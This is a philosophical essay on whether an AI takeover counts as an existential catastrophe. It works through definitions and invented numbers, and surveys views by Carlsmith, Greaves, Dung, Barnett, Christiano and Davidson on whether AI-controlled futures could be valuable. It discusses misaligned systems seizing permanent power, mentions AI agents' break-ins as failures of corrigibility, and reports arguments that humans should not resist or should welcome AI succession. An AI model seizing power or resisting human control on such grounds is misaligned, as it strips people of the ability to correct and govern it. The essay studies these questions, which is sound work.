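In a long footnote to his definition, Carlsmith discusses how the set of futures open to humanity determines its potential, a question that Ord deliberately left open. Ord suggests that potential might be the value of the best future in the set. An existential catastrophe would then occur when the best remaining future was worth only a small fraction of the best one humanity could have reached before. Alternatively, potential might be the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

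Carlsmith sees a problem with measuring humanity's potential by the best future that remains open. He writes that jumping out of a window is open to him, even though he won't do it. A totalitarian government, or AI systems that have seized power, could likewise bring about a wonderful future if they wanted to, so that future counts as open. By this measure, a takeover might destroy none of humanity's potential, however unlikely the systems were to choose that future.

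Greaves makes a similar objection. She imagines a global dictatorship that people have only a 1% chance of ever overthrowing, and thinks it could still be an existential catastrophe even though the best future remains possible. She also doubts that any future becomes strictly impossible, because even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore it atom for atom.

Carlsmith's word "realistically" may be meant to exclude such possibilities. But Greaves argues that a realistic possibility differs from a bare one in how probable it is. Once probabilities matter, it is more natural to use expected value.

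She also rejects the version that assumes the best possible policy. Many worrying scenarios are catastrophes because no one expects humanity to follow the best policy in them, so this definition would leave them out. The same problem arises for AI takeover if AI systems count as part of humanity, because assuming that they will behave as well as possible removes the reason to worry about them.

Expected value takes account of how likely the systems are to choose well, but Carlsmith finds problems with it too. It requires an opinion about how good the future was going to be before the takeover. And if the probabilities are someone's degrees of belief, bad news alone can lower the expected value. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than people had thought, the expected value of the future might fall drastically, and the discovery would then count as an existential catastrophe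 even though it had harmed no one.

### One takeover under two definitions

Suppose the best future open to humanity before a takeover is worth 100, but the expected value of the future is only 40 because a lot could go wrong. Misaligned AI systems then take permanent control. They are capable of producing a future worth 90, but given their objectives, the expected value is now 5. Immediate extinction would be worth 0.

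If potential is the best open future, the loss is

(100 − 90) / 100 = 10%.

If potential is expected value, the loss is

(40 − 5) / 40 = 87.5%.

Both calculations describe the same event and use the same forecast of what the AI systems will do. Whether either loss is "drastic" depends on the threshold:

| Loss must exceed | Best open future (10% lost) | Expected value (87.5% lost) |
|---|---|---|
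| 5% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 50% | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 90% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

A threshold of 5% is far too low for any of the definitions above. The other two come from Greaves, who says that one might set the threshold at 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable. She considers this vagueness appropriate because the concept is vague. In the example, though, the takeover is an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%. Even the result at 90% would change if the expected value after the takeover were 3 instead of 5, because the loss would then be 92.5%. Nobody could estimate the value of the long-term future that precisely. One could avoid the threshold by estimating the size of the expected loss directly, but the final premise requires a yes-or-no answer.

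The 10% figure also assumes that what the AI systems could do is part of humanity's potential. Suppose it isn't, because the systems are not moral agents, and suppose the best future people could still reach by their own efforts is worth 2. The loss, measured by the best future still open to humanity, is then 98%.

The expected-value figure depends on the starting point. Suppose the 40 came from a 50% chance of takeover, with the future worth 75 on average if humans kept control and 5 if they didn't. If people had already thought a takeover 95% likely, the expected value beforehand would have been only 8.5:

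0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 75 = 8.5.

The takeover would then reduce expected value from 8.5 to 5, a loss of about 41%, and would not count even at the 50% threshold. Greaves notes that an event that is already almost certain can't reduce expected value by much when it happens. This matters for Carlsmith's argument because anyone who assumes his first four premises already expects a worse future than people do today. Compared with a future in which humans had kept control, the loss is 70 out of 75, or 93%. Carlsmith's definition doesn't specify which comparison to use, so a reader who wants to use expected value has to choose one.

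### Separating the event from the news of it

Greaves offers a way to avoid counting bad news as a catastrophe. In her example, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly has AI technology that makes it impossible to overthrow. People outside its inner circle have good reason to hope for rescue until they discover the technology. She thinks the catastrophe was the takeover, not the discovery.

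An example with invented numbers illustrates her solution. Suppose that before the discovery, people reasonably believe they have a 90% chance of overthrowing the regime. The future would be worth 40 if they succeeded and 2 if they failed, so its expected value is 36.2. When they learn that the regime is permanent, the expected value falls to 2, a loss of about 94%. This calculation conditions on the discovery, meaning it uses what people should believe given that the discovery has happened.

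Greaves prefers an operation called counterfactual imaging, which evaluates how things would go if the discovery were to happen, leaving unchanged anything the discovery wouldn't cause. Finding evidence of the regime's technology doesn't give the regime that technology, so the chance of overthrowing the regime stays at 90%, and in most of the possibilities considered the evidence is misleading. The expected value remains 36.2, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. The takeover does lower the expected value under imaging, because it makes the future worse.

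For AI, this would date a catastrophe to when misaligned systems gained lasting control, even if people found out ten years later. It would also deal with Carlsmith's shrinking universe example, since measuring the universe doesn't change its size.

Another solution is to use objective probabilities, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. The chance that a dictatorship will last can be close to 100% even if none of its subjects knows it. Greaves takes this option seriously but finds it hard to say which science should supply the probabilities. Physics, psychology and political science might each give a different chance of the same revolution. She prefers to use the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, so two people with different evidence may disagree about whether an event is an existential catastrophe without either being mistaken.

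### Extinction, survival without power, and dystopia

The disempowerment premise could be true if humans go extinct, survive comfortably without power, or live in lasting misery. The table continues the example, with an expected value of 40 before the takeover. It assumes that the AI systems are expected to create nothing of value for themselves but could still choose to produce a future worth 90.

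| Outcome for people | Expected value afterwards | Loss of expected value | Loss of best open future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Comfortable lives on Earth without power | 1 | 97.5% | 10% |
| Lasting misery | −20 | 150% | 10% |

Human extinction is the simplest case if the AI systems create nothing of value. Carlsmith and Greaves would count it as an existential catastrophe if they use expected value, and Bostrom would count it as one because it is a flawed realisation. Ord would agree unless the systems were moral agents with good futures open to them. If the systems created something of great value, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe by any of these definitions. The definitions concern the whole future, so an outcome can be monstrous without meeting them.

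An outcome can be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives and nobody suffers. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's view that locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential is much greater. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child may be perfectly happy at the time but lose most of what life could have offered.

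Bostrom's figures suggest how large the loss could be. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, that would be 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. His lower bound for biological humans in the accessible universe is 10^34 years of life. If value increases in proportion to the amount of good life, people who kept only the Earth would have lost almost all the potential value. Someone who thinks one flourishing planet is most of what matters would replace the 1 in the table with a much higher number and might find no drastic loss.

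Ord calls lasting misery an unrecoverable dystopia and explicitly counts it as an existential catastrophe. The 150% in the table means that the future is worse than extinction would have been, although a loss of potential seems to be capped at 100%. The best argument against measuring the loss by the best future still open is in the last column, where the loss is 10% in all three cases because powerful rulers could always decide to behave better.

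The definitions also affect when the catastrophe happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, but they think the regime did most of the damage when it took power. The same reasoning would apply if AI systems took permanent control and humans died out centuries later for an unrelated reason.

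Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Under their definition, entering it is an existential catastrophe because most of the expected value is lost, and a later escape would be an enormous gain that offset the loss. Carlsmith's argument would not count a similar AI takeover if people later escaped, because his fifth premise requires a permanent loss of power.

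Under each of these definitions, an outcome can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody opposed it. Ord's examples of dystopias that people might want include a world where humans deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. Carlsmith's final premise excludes this case because it covers only unintentional disempowerment.

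### What follows if readers choose their own definition

Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own definition because he is mainly interested in the broad category of events that people who care about the long-term future should be extremely concerned to prevent. This avoids a long argument about definitions, but it also means that two people can agree on every fact about a takeover and still give the final premise different probabilities.

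Suppose several readers accept the example and agree that the expected value of 5 comes from a 5% chance that the AI systems would produce the future worth 90 and a 95% chance of one worth about 0.5. A reader who uses expected value with a 50% threshold will be certain that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because the expected loss is about 87.5%. A reader who sets the threshold at 90%, or who judges by the best open future, will be certain that it isn't.

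Another reader might judge the takeover by how the future actually turns out, which Greaves considers a reasonable alternative. If the future would otherwise have been worth 40, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only in the 95% of cases where the systems produce almost nothing of value. This reader would give the final premise a probability of 95%. The other readers would have to change their definitions to reach the same figure, however much they learned about the AI systems' capabilities or intentions.

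Judged by its actual outcome, helping someone across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it changed which people were later born and so led, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong, since nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship or had any reason not to help.

Carlsmith's 95% is easiest to understand as a probability about how the future would actually turn out. If he meant expected value by his own credences, he could in principle work out from them whether a takeover was a catastrophe, which would leave little to assign a probability to. He notes this difficulty in his footnote and suggests that such a probability should concern what he would believe after, say, six months of thought. He doesn't say whether the 95% is about the actual outcome or about what he would believe after reflection. The remaining 5%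 could be the chance that AI systems would make something good of the future, or the chance that he would think better of their prospects after more thought.

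## Whether a future controlled by AI systems could be valuable

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems might do something good with the future after disempowering humanity. He writes that if they would try to by default, disempowerment would do much less expected harm to the future, and perhaps to the present too. He mentions several reasons to expect this. Intelligent agents might converge on similar objectives, either because the objectives are right or because cooperation benefits the agents. The systems might be conscious, enjoy their existence or get what they want. Their objectives might also overlap with human ones. He argues only against convergence and leaves the other possibilities open.

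In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the value of unaligned AI systems, meaning ones that aren't trying to do what people want, flourishing on their own terms. He guessed that this would recover about 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building them. He added that after more thought he might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

The 25% is consistent with different probabilities for Carlsmith's final premise. If it stands for a 25% chance of a future as good as the one humanity lost and a 75% chance of a worthless one, a reader who judges by actual outcomes would put the premise at 75%. If the systems are certain to produce a quarter of the lost value, a reader who counts losing half the value as an existential catastrophe would put the premise at 100%.

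Christiano was also guessing about unaligned AI in general. Many unaligned systems would never take permanent control, and there is no reason to think the ones that did would be typical.

### Would intelligent agents come to share the right values?

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers and rejects the view that machines that reason well in general should, like people, also reason well about right and wrong. The philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant facts and learning to respond to other facts depend on each other. If he is right, it would be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a generally intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with better judgement than humans in every field could also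 reconsider its own goals, and would see that making paperclips is not worth a lifetime's effort. Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. That example is suggestive at best, since some of those scientists were among the regime's victims and all of them had human upbringings.

The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning" (quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*). Müller and Cannon object that the argument for existential risk requires a broader kind of intelligence, for which the thesis is false. The mathematician Olle Häggström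 (2021) defends the standard argument against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, and concludes that the argument survives a careful analysis of the concepts.

Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Great intelligence and good goals could still go together nearly all the time in practice, which is what matters for the final premise. But Carlsmith does not expect the rightness of certain goals to produce such a pattern. He argues that if someone programs a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

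Dung argues that a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and still have no desire to act on them. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will judge any proposed change to its goals by how many paperclips would result, and adopting moral goals would usually mean fewer. It could reconsider its goals, as Müller and Cannon think, but it would have no motive to do so.

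Humans seem to revise their final goals after reflection, which looks like a counterexample. Dung gives two answers. The first is that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Dung concedes a lot here, because people who share those drives lead very different moral lives, so fixed drives would leave open how an agent acts morally. The second is that humans and machines may differ, since the training that gives an AI system its goals may work independently of its reasoning.

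Häggström had earlier described an argument from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, that a superintelligence must be moral. If there are objective moral truths (moral realism), it is possible to know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it (moral internalism), then a superintelligence would know the moral truths and want to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks the true share is lower because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

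Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI system might be neither. Dung argues that even the strong version offers no protection. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could say all the right things and feel no motivation to act on them. They deny only that she is making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same about an AI system that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone, but that would not make the system any less dangerous.

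Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Systems can become excellent at maximising almost any reward. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. This shows that a narrow system can be skilled without having worthwhile aims. Railton's hypothesis, however, is about general intelligence, and Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real problems. A better test than game-playing programs would be to train equally large general systems towards good and bad goals and see whether those with bad goals turned out worse at science or planning.

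The earlier premises also count against the view that intelligent systems converge on good values. The final premise applies only after AI systems have taken power from everyone against their makers' intentions. If intelligence reliably led to good values, most systems able to do this would not have done it. An optimist has to suppose either that the systems acquired good values later or that taking power was right. Dung says in a footnote that if human extinction were morally good, a moral superintelligence might bring it about, and people probably ought not to resist.

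### Cooperation with people who have lost power

An agent with no moral motives may still treat others well because it expects to deal with them again. In the simplest case, it gains G by taking what another party has, and loses L if that party retaliates, which happens with probability p. Self-interest favours restraint only if

p × L > G.

Once people have permanently lost power, p is close to zero. AI systems might still keep promises to one another, but that would not protect anyone who had nothing to offer these systems and no way to threaten them.

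Some decision theorists have a more exotic reason to expect cooperation. Two agents that reason alike will tend to make the same choice, so an agent that decides to be kind to the weak has some evidence that similar agents elsewhere, including much stronger ones, will also be kind to those weaker than themselves. The agent might then have reason to be kind even to those who can never return the kindness. Carlsmith cites this work and finds it harder to assess than the appeal to intrinsic rightness. He replies that the incentive depends on an agent's circumstances, especially its power relative to the agents whose choices are correlated with its own. He thinks it unwise to count on such incentives when AI systems are much more powerful than humans. He also notes that intelligent and strategic humans have committed many atrocities.

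Christiano is more hopeful about at least some unaligned systems. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. His argument that good successors exist begins with the golden rule. If aligning AI is very difficult, humanity's position towards an unaligned AI may resemble its position towards an alien civilisation, and he would want aliens to show consideration for humans if the roles were reversed.

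Christiano then imagines a civilisation that builds AI by simulating a planet, waiting for intelligent life to evolve there, and handing the simulated people control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and gain someone else's, which he thinks far better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. To stop selfish civilisations from profiting, the simulators would check whether the simulated people would make the same offer in their place. Because people cannot be sure they aren't in such a simulation themselves, they would also have a selfish reason to be generous. Christiano admits the scheme is bizarre and hopelessly impractical. One reader objected that predicting what simulated aliens would do might be about as hard as aligning AI.

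Christiano's scheme is a poor guide to takeovers because its successors receive power only after showing that they would give it away, whereas the systems in Carlsmith's argument take power that nobody offered them. Some of these systems might still be kind to those they defeated, but by taking power they have failed the closest practical version of Christiano's test.

Experiments could measure whether AI agents deal fairly with weaker parties that cannot punish them. But the agents' developers can still retrain them or switch them off, and the agents may know this. Fair behaviour in those conditions is therefore little evidence of how they would behave if nobody had power over them.

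### Conscious machines and satisfied preferences

The lives of AI systems might have value even if the systems cared about no one else. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* considers this possibility under several moral views, including total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being regardless of who has it. On this view, a civilisation of contented AI systems might be as good as one of contented people if AI systems are conscious, or if satisfied preferences matter even without consciousness. Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral.

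He expects two objections. The first is that aligned systems are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. Barnett sees little reason to think so. A machine that wanted only paperclips could still take conscious satisfaction in making them, much as people take satisfaction in luxury watches. Consciousness also seems to have evolved more than once. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories of consciousness, such as global workspace theory, explain it by how a mind processes information, and a machine might process information in a similar way.

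The other objection is that people, or AI systems that shared their preferences, would deliberately fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett replies that few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people usually bring conscious creatures into existence to use them, as with animals raised for meat. He thinks that humans who succeeded in aligning AI would mostly spend the proceeds on comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. The number of conscious machines would then depend on whether they were cheaper to run than unconscious ones, which would be much the same whoever was in charge.

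Barnett's argument for neutrality about a takeover concerns only the long-term future. He thinks human extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die, and that aligning AI is clearly valuable for people who exist now.

One commenter replied that total utilitarians should want alignment anyway because it keeps options open. If machines turn out to have lives worth living, people still in control can choose to let them spread. Barnett answered that this gives arbitrary priority to human values, since the present generation will be replaced either by its descendants or by AI. Another commenter said that keeping options open is valuable only if whoever controls the resources will choose well, and expected most of the value in a human-led future to come from people deliberately trying to create it.

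How much well-being these deliberate efforts produce matters more than the share of people who make them. Suppose 1% of the resources in a human-led future go to people who want to create as much well-being as possible, and they create 1,000 times as much per unit of resources as a factory does by accident. Then that 1% yields about ten times as much well-being as all the rest. An AI civilisation in which nobody aimed at well-being would lose most of the value, even if every machine in it was mildly content. Barnett could answer that some conscious AI systems would care about conscious experience too. But even if humans seldom try to maximise well-being, as he argues, their rare attempts could still be important.

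Consciousness could also make an AI-controlled future worse if the AI systems didn't care about suffering. Pain guides the behaviour of animals, and an AI system might build workers that felt something like pain if that was an efficient way to direct them. Another of Barnett's readers doubted that very intelligent minds would need such a crude signal but thought that fear and stress might be useful to them. This reader also expected machines to spend far more time working than enjoying the results.

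Christiano distinguishes being able to suffer from having preferences that are good to satisfy. A creature that can suffer deserves decent treatment, but that doesn't mean anyone should be happy with whatever it would do to the universe. He thinks people who hope for the best picture AI systems as children who will go on to make their own strange art. He suggests it would be just as accurate to picture a fully automated PepsiCo spreading across the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. He also worries that developers will be able to make systems that are extremely good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubts their moral worth looks like a monster.

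There is very little usable evidence about whether an AI system is conscious. Asking a language model gives almost no evidence, since it learned to talk about inner life from people who have one. Researchers can check whether a system has the features that a given theory of consciousness requires, but they don't agree on the theory. Octopuses and humans both had to find food and avoid being eaten. Barnett argues that AI systems might face similar pressures if they learned to act in a complicated physical world under the same constraints. That condition may not hold for the systems people build.

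### Values learned from human data

The hope that AI systems would share some human values is the easiest of these to connect to existing technology. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Barnett expects their preferences to resemble those in the data, though not to match them, and he doubts that the systems people build will have goals as alien as making paperclips. Alignment work may not determine whether AI systems share some human values, since aligned and unaligned systems would start from similar data.

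Davidson (2025) goes further in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labels a rough research note. He works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that current models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most humans. In his view, evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely.

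Davidson recognises that the systems that seize power are not average, so the niceness of an average model is not directly relevant to a takeover. He is less certain about the values of future AI systems than about those of humans, so learning that a system has taken over should change his opinion of it a great deal. But he thinks that whether a system takes over depends mainly on its corrigibility, or willingness to accept human correction and control, and less on its long-term goals. Training might instil decent values without instilling restraint.

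Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 90% of advanced systems have broadly good values and 10% have bad ones. If a system with bad values is 20 times as likely to seize power (40% against 2%), then the probability that a system that has seized power has good values is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 31%.

If restraint has little to do with values, so that a system with bad values is only twice as likely to seize power (20% against 10%), the probability that a system that seizes power has good values is 82%. If good values were enough for a good future and bad values always ruined it, a reader with the first set of numbers might put the final premise near 70%, and one with the second near 20%. Carlsmith's 95% is higher than both, and requires a stronger link between bad values and seizing power, a lower opinion of AI values to begin with, or the belief that broadly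 good values would not be good enough.

Broadly good values might not be enough. A system could learn human concepts without caring about what they describe, as Dung's example of an amoral ethics professor illustrates. A system that shared only some human values might also produce a worse future than one that shared none. If it valued human survival but not health or freedom, it might keep people alive in conditions nobody would choose.

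Davidson has doubts about extrapolating from today's models. Developers are running out of internet text, and he expects them to train future systems largely on automated tasks with automated rewards, such as playing games and writing software. This training would encourage drives like making steady progress and avoiding unnecessary work. A system that ran the world with those drives might create almost nothing of value. He still expects such systems to retain some concern for people from the rest of their training, so they would waste large parts of the future but also create a good deal of value. He adds that the balance could vary by industry, since systems for teaching or counselling would get much more practice at kindness than systems for manufacturing.

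Observations of real systems provide some evidence on this question, unlike on most questions about consciousness. Researchers can examine whether a model's apparent kindness persists when it works unsupervised, or after long training on automated tasks. In Davidson's terms, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were failures of corrigibility. They provide little evidence about whether the same systems would govern well, and no experiment has yet put a system in a position where it could safely show what goals it would pursue over the next million years.

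### How good the human future would have been

The final premise compares two futures, so its probability also depends on what people would have done if they had kept control. Carlsmith does not estimate how good the future would have been under human control.

William MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) gives some grounds for pessimism about a future run by humans. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) summarises the series as arguing that much of the future's expected value lies in the small set of outcomes close to the best possible. A civilisation could avoid every obvious disaster and still miss most of the value it could have achieved by getting one difficult moral question wrong. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, doubts that humans will get these questions right or act on the answers. The blogger guesses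 that a future nobody steers by moral values would be worth less than a tenth of one that follows a fair compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best future. On these guesses, an unguided human future would be worth less than 1% of the best.

If that is right, an AI takeover might destroy much less than it seems to. But this depends on the AI systems producing something of value. The table puts the best possible future at 100 and extinction at 0, and gives the share of expected value that a takeover would destroy:

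| Expected value if humans keep control | AI-controlled future worth 0 | AI-controlled future worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% lost | 99% lost |
| 1 | 100% lost | 50% lost |

Pessimism about humans makes no difference in the column where the AI systems create nothing of value. It matters only when combined with some optimism about AI systems, and then even slight optimism about them can bring the loss down to the threshold.

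Bentham's Bulldog also offers a reason to value human control more highly. The essay's main claim is that people should eventually hand most important decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their minds for good reasons. They should do so only after strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, and after the systems have shown good judgement on less important matters. An AI takeover would skip all of these conditions, and Bentham's Bulldog worries about amoral, profit-seeking systems gaining control. A careful handover is possible only while people still have something to hand over. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will manage it and reach a future worth 100, and that otherwise they reach one worth 1. Then the expected value of human control is

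0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8,

and a takeover that leads to a future worth 0.5 destroys about 98% of it. Someone who shares the blogger's high hopes for AI-led futures may therefore have more reason than most people to consider a takeover catastrophic. The reply would be that humans are very unlikely to make such a handover, and Bentham's Bulldog does fear that they will ignore moral advice they dislike.

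Keeping AI systems under control does not guarantee that humanity as a whole will decide its future. One person or a small group might use obedient AI systems to seize power, and Davidson leans towards thinking that this would be worse than a takeover by the AI systems themselves. He thinks the kind of person who would do it is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and callous. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in a machine, and a dictator might mishandle threats or dangerous technologies that a superintelligence would understand. However, a dictator could take advice from AI and might behave better once secure and rich. Most humans also want recognisably human things, such as friendship and pleasure.

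A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled earlier discussions of the same question, some of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering. The participants had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover.

Davidson's view is compatible with a very high probability for the final premise, since both kinds of takeover might be existential catastrophes. It lowers the probability only if human takeover is a likely alternative. Suppose a future under broad human control is worth 50, one under a human dictator 10, and one under AI systems 12. If the chance of a dictatorship without an AI takeover is 30%, the expected value of the future without an AI takeover is 38, and an AI takeover destroys 68% of it. If the chance is 90%, the expected value is only 14, and the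 loss is 14%. The history of dictatorships gives some idea of how people use power over others, though no dictator has had obedient machines in place of an army or been able to rule forever.

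## Value judgments behind the final premise

People could agree on everything AI systems would do after taking power and still disagree about whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Some would object that nobody had consented to it. Others would reply that people who are never born lose nothing, or that the AI systems had as good a claim to the future as humans did.

### Power taken without consent

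Carlsmith objects to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. He wants humanity to keep control until it is mature enough to understand its options. He says he is not assuming that humans should always keep power, and he denies that they have "some deep right to power over AI systems we build".

A takeover can be wrong because people didn't consent to it, even if it doesn't make the future worse. A surgeon who cures a patient by operating against her will has wronged her, though she may live longer and more happily as a result. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe by the value of the paths civilisation could take, so a wrong that left those paths as good as before would not count. It is also unclear who would have done the wrong. A system that can't respond to moral reasons isn't guilty of anything. The developers who released it might be very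 guilty, even if the outcome was good, because they risked the lives of billions of people who had no say.

One way consent could matter to the long-term future is through its consequences. People who choose a path deliberately, after long thought, may choose a better one than a misaligned system would. This seems to be a large part of Carlsmith's concern. But anyone who compared the two futures knowing what the AI systems would do, and what people would have done instead, would already have counted any such benefit.

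The other possibility is that self-government is part of what makes humanity's future good, whatever people decide to do with it. A world run by AI would then lack something even if everyone in it was healthy, loved and free to do almost anything except decide how the world was run. Whether the final premise holds depends on how much value would be lost. Suppose a future under human control is worth 50, extinction is worth 0, and the AI-controlled future is exactly as good as the human one except that people don't govern themselves. If an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than half of the future's value, the AI takeover counts as one only if self-government is worth more than 25, which is more than everything else in the future combined. Someone could believe that, but many people who would fight for self-government would hesitate to rank it above health, friendship, knowledge and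 everything else put together.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the existential danger in people permanently losing the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. People often delegate decisions while keeping this ability. The paper adds that the loss must be extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential. Readers still have to decide whether the ability is part of that potential or only a safeguard for it. As a safeguard, it would be worth a lot under rulers who might make mistakes and very little under rulers who were certain to govern well.

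People might also give up power willingly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists", who are open to digital beings replacing humanity, and an attempt in 2015 to found a religion, Way of the Future, that would worship a godhead based on AI. The final premise excludes a handover that humanity chose with full understanding, but few real handovers would clearly meet that standard. A majority cannot consent on behalf of a minority, and misaligned systems might have talked the majority into the handover. People manipulated into surrendering power would not meet Carlsmith's condition that they know what they are doing and why. Future generations could not consent either, but that is true of any decision that shapes their lives, including one to keep machines under human control.

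### Claims that AI systems might have

Carlsmith thinks that sophisticated AI systems may be moral patients and may eventually have just claims to political rights and autonomy. People could seriously harm such systems by carelessly using, confining and training them. He gives this as a further reason to care about alignment. People would have to force an unwilling system to work, but a system that wants to do what they ask may be no worse off for doing it. He adds that people have very little idea how to tell which systems deserve moral concern.

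A just claim to rights does not entitle anyone to rule. A man unjustly imprisoned by a town is entitled to go free, and perhaps to fight his way out, but not to govern the town forever. Carlsmith points out that some moral patients will try to seize power and be willing to harm people in the process.

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), citing Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom among others, discusses a more troubling possibility. Some philosophers hold that beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities may have a higher moral status. If so, machines that surpassed humans in these capacities might have a legitimate dominant claim on scarce resources, even at humanity's expense. That might justify giving machines most of the land and energy, but it is harder to see how it would justify letting them take these by force or exclude people from every decision afterwards. Many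 people would also reject ranking moral status by capacity, because it seems to imply that some humans count for more than others.

The final premise is about value, so the welfare of AI systems bears on it more directly than their rights do. Their welfare can raise the value of a future they control, as in Barnett's argument about contented machines, or lower the value of a future that humans control. Suppose the people in a human-controlled future have lives worth 50 in total, but the machines that work for them suffer so much that the whole future is worth only 10. A takeover would instead lead to a future worth 6, all of it from the lives of surviving people. The takeover would then destroy 40% of the value, but someone who ignored the machines' suffering would compare 50 with 6 and put the loss at 88%. People could avoid this suffering by treating their machines well, which successful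 alignment would make easier if Carlsmith is right about willing systems.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Thorstad mentions three reasons to reject the final premise, but he defends none of them and bases his own case on other objections. The first is that creating additional people with good lives does not make the world better.

Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, examined the inference that if someone would be happy if born, then that person ought to be born. He replied that non-existent people are not a special kind of people, so nobody loses out by never being born. Thorstad cites a later paper on the same theme. Narveson later wrote that his main point was that utilitarianism requires making people happy, but not creating happy people.

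If he is right, most of the usual argument for calling extinction an existential catastrophe fails. Killing everyone alive would still be terrible, but the trillions of people who might have lived later would lose nothing by never existing.

Derek Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, explained that Narveson wanted to replace the principle that people should increase happiness with a "person-affecting" one, on which it is better to do what affects people for the better. The best-known difficulty for this principle is what Parfit named the non-identity problem. Any large change in how people live alters who meets whom and when they have children, so a few generations after an AI takeover, no one alive would have existed without it. The hard-to-believe result is that the takeover would not have made any of them worse off, however poor their lives were, as long as those lives were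 worth living.

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, the other philosopher Thorstad cites here, has an answer that preserves much of Narveson's view. He thinks well-being is valuable on the condition that someone exists to have it, but that it doesn't matter who that is. He compares two outcomes, in which each number is one person's well-being and Ω marks a person who never exists:

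P = (5, 3, Ω)

Q = (5, Ω, 5)

Outcomes P and Q each contain two people, and only the first person exists in both. Q is better than P because its people do better, even though it makes no particular person better off. This is not a reason to add a third person. Frick argues that in many situations, adding people with worthwhile lives makes the world neither better nor worse.

Nearly everyone accepts that it is bad to create a miserable person. In *Adding Happy People*, Theron Pummer argues that no one has adequately explained why it isn't also good to create a happy one. He concludes that there is about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives on other planets as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Someone who wants to treat the two cases differently has to find a better explanation or accept the difference as a basic fact about morality.

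John Broome also rejects neutrality about new people, but draws a more cautious conclusion. He has defended a form of the critical-level view, on which adding n people who each have well-being w changes the value of the world by

n × (w − c),

where c is the level at which a new life makes no difference. If future people would have a well-being of 5, they make the world better if c is 3 and worse if c is 6. Frick reports that Broome does not claim to know where c lies. Broome thinks the absence of so many lives is probably very important, and he inclines towards thinking it bad, but he isn't yet sure.

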